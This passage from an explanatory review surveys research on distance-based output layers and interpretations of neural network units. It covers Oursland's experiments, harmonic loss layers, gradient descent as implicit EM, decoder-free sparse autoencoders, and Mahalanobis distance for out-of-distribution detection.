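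The failure of the ReLU intensity version also has a simpler explanation, which is that a third of its output units never became active. For any one class, about 90% of the training images belong to other classes, so training mostly pushes that class's output down. Once a ReLU output is zero for every image, its gradient is also zero and the unit cannot recover. This problem with training that layout is not evidence about what units in ordinary networks represent.

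Oursland then replaced the output layer with one that computes the distance from a learned reference point for each class, with an adjustable weight for every coordinate. After longer training, these networks reached 97.3% to 97.6% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for the ordinary ReLU network. Their accuracy was almost the same whether the correct class had to have the nearest reference or the farthest. The explicit distance calculation therefore worked well in these networks, but its success did not depend on inputs being close to their own class's reference.

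Other researchers have built similar output layers. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025) replaces the usual dot product with the straight-line distance to a learned point for each class, which makes the weight vectors correspond to class centres. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (2026) extends this to other distance formulas and relates L1 distance to class medians instead of means. Both layers have distance built in, as Schlegel and colleagues' network does, so they are not evidence about ordinary units.

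Oursland's later paper *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) treats class scores as negative distances and shows that training assigns each image to competing classes in proportion to their softmax probabilities, much as a clustering algorithm assigns points to clusters. The algebra holds for any scores, and Oursland writes that reading them as distances "motivates the framework rather than carrying the mathematics". *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (Oursland, 2026) uses the clustering idea to design a one-layer network that learns prototypes of digits without labels. A linear probe on its features reached 93.4% accuracy, compared with 90.3% for a standard sparse autoencoder, though Oursland cautions that there were few trials.

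Mahalanobis distance has a more established use in detecting inputs unlike the training data. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, 2026) describes a relative version of the distance as a common method for this task. The paper improves on existing methods with statistical models that allow classes to differ in how their examples are spread. The gains were largest when the classes did differ in this way and had few examples each. In this use, people add a separate distance calculation to a classifier to check whether an input resembles anything in the training data, which the class label doesn't show.
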